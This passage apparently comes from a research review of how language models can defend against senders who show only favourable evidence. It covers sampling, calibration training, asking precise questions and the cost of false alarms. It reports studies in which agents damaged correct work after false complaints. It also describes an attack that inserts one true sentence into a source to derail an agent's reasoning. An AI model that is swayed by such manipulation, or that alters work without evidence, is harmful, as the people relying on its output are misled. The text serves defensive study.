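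The researchers compared this method with ordinary training on the correct probabilities. With ordinary training, the models' log-odds drifted by 1.01 and 1.11 after eight repeats. A drift of 1.01 would move a belief from 50% to about 73%. The new method reduced the drift by 91% and 89%, so the same belief would move by only about two points. The models' errors in responding to new evidence also fell, by 41% and 44%, so they had not simply learned to ignore all evidence.

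Huang and colleagues supplied the records and assumed they were correct. They did not test an adversary, but they did simulate a loop in which a confident model caused more of its own conclusions to come back to it as reports. This training does not teach a model to find a source the sender left out. The largest models may not need the training, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already counted copies almost perfectly when Shao and colleagues gave them the relationship in numbers.

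Simply telling a model who is speaking may do little to protect it. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) tested this defence on an agent that had to choose among published items. Presenting each description as its publisher's own statement, without changing the text, worked less well against an attack than enforcing a rule about what publishers may say about whom.

### Getting the missing evidence

With all the defences so far, the receiver still sees only the evidence the sender chose to show. The most direct remedy is to get the evidence the sender left out. The receiver could run its own search, take a random sample, ask for particular facts or announce in advance what it will accept.

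Igoe and colleagues tested how well models choose evidence for themselves. Each model saw a hypothesis and a list of sixteen experiments with hidden results, and chose which result to reveal first. They measured, in bits, how much that result reduced uncertainty about the hypothesis. Settling a question that began at 50:50 would gain 1 bit.

| How the first experiment was chosen | Information gained (bits) |
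|---|---|
| At random | 0.023 |
| By asking a model directly, best result | 0.062 |
| By calculating expected information, with imagined results | 0.155 |

In the last method, a program generated two hypothetical results for each experiment, one that supported the experiment's own hypothesis and one that did not. A trained model estimated how much each result would reduce uncertainty about the main hypothesis, and the program chose the experiment with the largest expected reduction. This took five model calls for every experiment on the list. The method had a clear advantage in two of the three areas of biology but tied with the leading commercial models in the third.

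A receiver that chooses its own evidence can therefore learn far more than one that samples blindly. But these models chose from a complete list of experiments. A buyer who searches the web for a product may find mostly its manufacturer's pages, and a research agent that bases its queries on its current hypothesis can create the same feedback loop that misled the simulated chatbot users.

Searching also introduces errors. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), agents ran a chemistry simulator that produced very long reports. Agents that had to navigate a report through a table of contents calculated the correct value about as often as those given the whole report in the prompt, but they gave it as their answer less often. Telling the agents that the report was authoritative stopped them from skipping it and restored GPT-5.2's accuracy. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking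 Effectiveness* (2026) found that accuracy depends on how the retrieved evidence is organised as well as on having it.

Giving an agent a complete source may not protect it if someone can add to that source. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) describes an attack on agents that are given a whole scientific abstract or piece of code. The attacker picks one true sentence from several candidates and adds it to the source, weakening a step in the agent's reasoning without changing any of the facts. Agents that had answered correctly could then change their answer.

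Some systems search for omissions by comparing a text with other coverage of the same event. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this for news previews that are accurate but leave out something important from the full story. The system in *Latent Causal Void* (2026) writes out the missing fact and uses it to judge the article. Both depend on someone having published the missing fact.

#### Random samples

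Random sampling removes the sender's choice. Suppose the buyer in the ten-test example still has time for only four results but picks them at random. The table shows the possible outcomes for the product that passed four tests and failed six.

| Passes among the four results | Chance | Buyer's probability that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.1% | 16.5% |
| 1 | 38.1% | 30.8% |
| 2 | 42.9% | 50% |
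| 3 | 11.4% | 69.2% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 83.5% |

By choosing which tests to show, the manufacturer could always bring a naive buyer's confidence to 83.5%, but a random sample does so only once in 210 times. The buyer doesn't need to consider the manufacturer's motives, because the naive calculation is correct for a random sample. However, the manufacturer must commit to the full list of tests before the draw. Sampling also often misses rare facts. If one document in a hundred records a recall, a random sample of ten will find it only 10% of the time.

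The closest evidence from language models comes from the Liverpool group's video experiment. Models accepted far fewer false claims after seeing frames from across a video than after seeing frames arranged by a sender, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of selection. Batista and Griffiths found that random examples helped a lot, but they tested people.

#### Named facts and fixed standards

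A receiver can also ask a precise question, such as "How many tests did the laboratory run, and how many did the product pass?" A truthful manufacturer then has to disclose the failures or refuse to answer. A refusal is more informative than an omission from a brochure, because lack of space can't explain a refusal. If the sender might not know the answer, the difficulty from disclosure theory remains, because the receiver can't tell ignorance from concealment.

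None of the experiments described so far tested this defence by having a language model question a truthful but selective sender. MixTalk's receivers could check the sender's claims but not ask questions. The people who judged consultancies could ask questions, but still often failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Asking for more evidence can be safer than acting on an incomplete case. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), agents received false complaints about correct work and often damaged it by trying to repair it. The safe response was to leave the work alone and request the missing evidence. A safeguard that consulted a live signal cut the damage by 74%.

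Committing in advance to what will count has strong support in theory. In the five-aspect example, a well-chosen rule more than halved the listener's mistakes. In practice, before reading any brochure, an operator could list the facts that every supplier must provide, such as the failure rate and the number of tests. But a list alone may not be enough, since MixTalk's receivers had a complete list of attributes and still marked down missing ones only slightly.

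It is still unknown whether committing to a fixed standard of evidence helps language models. In the closest test, Liu and Gao had a model commit to an initial answer instead. The model gave a verdict on the code before it saw any notes, and then reconsidered. This raised accuracy by only about 5 points when the notes falsely said that the code was safe.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it needs | Tested against a selective sender? |
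|---|---|---|
| Correcting for selection | Knowledge of the selection rule and the number of facts in the pool | In simulations |
| Voting and judge review | Reviewers who make different mistakes | Yes, with little benefit |
| Support monitor | A reliable checker and a claim that one post could establish | Yes, with small models |
| Guidance on checks | Reliable checks | Partly: senders could also lie, but could not adapt |
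| Calibration training | Evidence like that used in training | No |
| Records of sources | Correct and complete records | No |
| Independent search and sampling | Access to the evidence pool | No direct test |
| Debate | An honest opponent with access to the same pool | Yes, with selection and argument mixed together |

These conditions are easier to meet in some settings than in others. A large buyer, an insurer or an arbitrator can require full records as a condition of doing business, which gives its AI system access to the evidence pool. An assistant that reads posts on a social network cannot require them, so it must rely on its own search, replies from other users, or a checker.

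It is harder to ensure that the receiver knows the selection rule, because the sender controls the rule and can change it. Warning simulated chatbot users that the material was selected helped them, but a receiver can't tell from such a warning how much to correct for the selection.

A checker can also make up for some missing access by triggering a search. Hu and colleagues suggest that an alarm could prompt a human reviewer to look for independent evidence, but they did not test this. The checker would find unsupported links, which is what it does best, and the reviewer, who can look beyond the feed, would decide.

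### The cost of doubting true claims

The mix of true and false claims in a test can hide how often a defence would raise false alarms in use. About two-thirds of the claims in the test of Grounded Monitor were rumours. Suppose an assistant meets 1,000 strongly promoted claims, of which only 100 are false. If the alarm worked as it did in the test, it would sound for about 91 of the false claims and 360 to 550 of the true ones. At least four in five alarms would be for true claims.

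The harm from a false alarm depends on how the assistant responds. Looking for more evidence takes time, but rejecting the claim may deny a patient a valid insurance payment. Assuming the worst about every omission does similar harm, as in the disclosure example. Training a model to resist its user's opinions also has a drawback, because it can make the model harder to correct.

A receiver may overreact even when a warning is right. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open models on a simple rule: choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody has priority. In half the cases, the candidate with priority also had the highest score. The models all began with the right answer. The researchers then withdrew the statement about priority, but in these cases the correct choice stayed the same.

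Accuracy fell from 100% to 46.7% when the statement was withdrawn but the correct answer stayed the same. When the withdrawal made a different candidate correct, accuracy was 93.1%. The models often abandoned a correct answer after losing one reason for it, even though they still had the scores. Similarly, a monitor that discredits one post in a feed could lead a model to reject a true claim that other posts support.

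Brief written reasoning raised accuracy to 74.5% in the first kind of case. Five of the models gained 8.6 points on this task when told to review the remaining evidence, but only 3.2 points on average across four tasks. Park and colleagues got much larger gains by training models on examples of withdrawn evidence, although they carried over only modestly to other kinds of reasoning.
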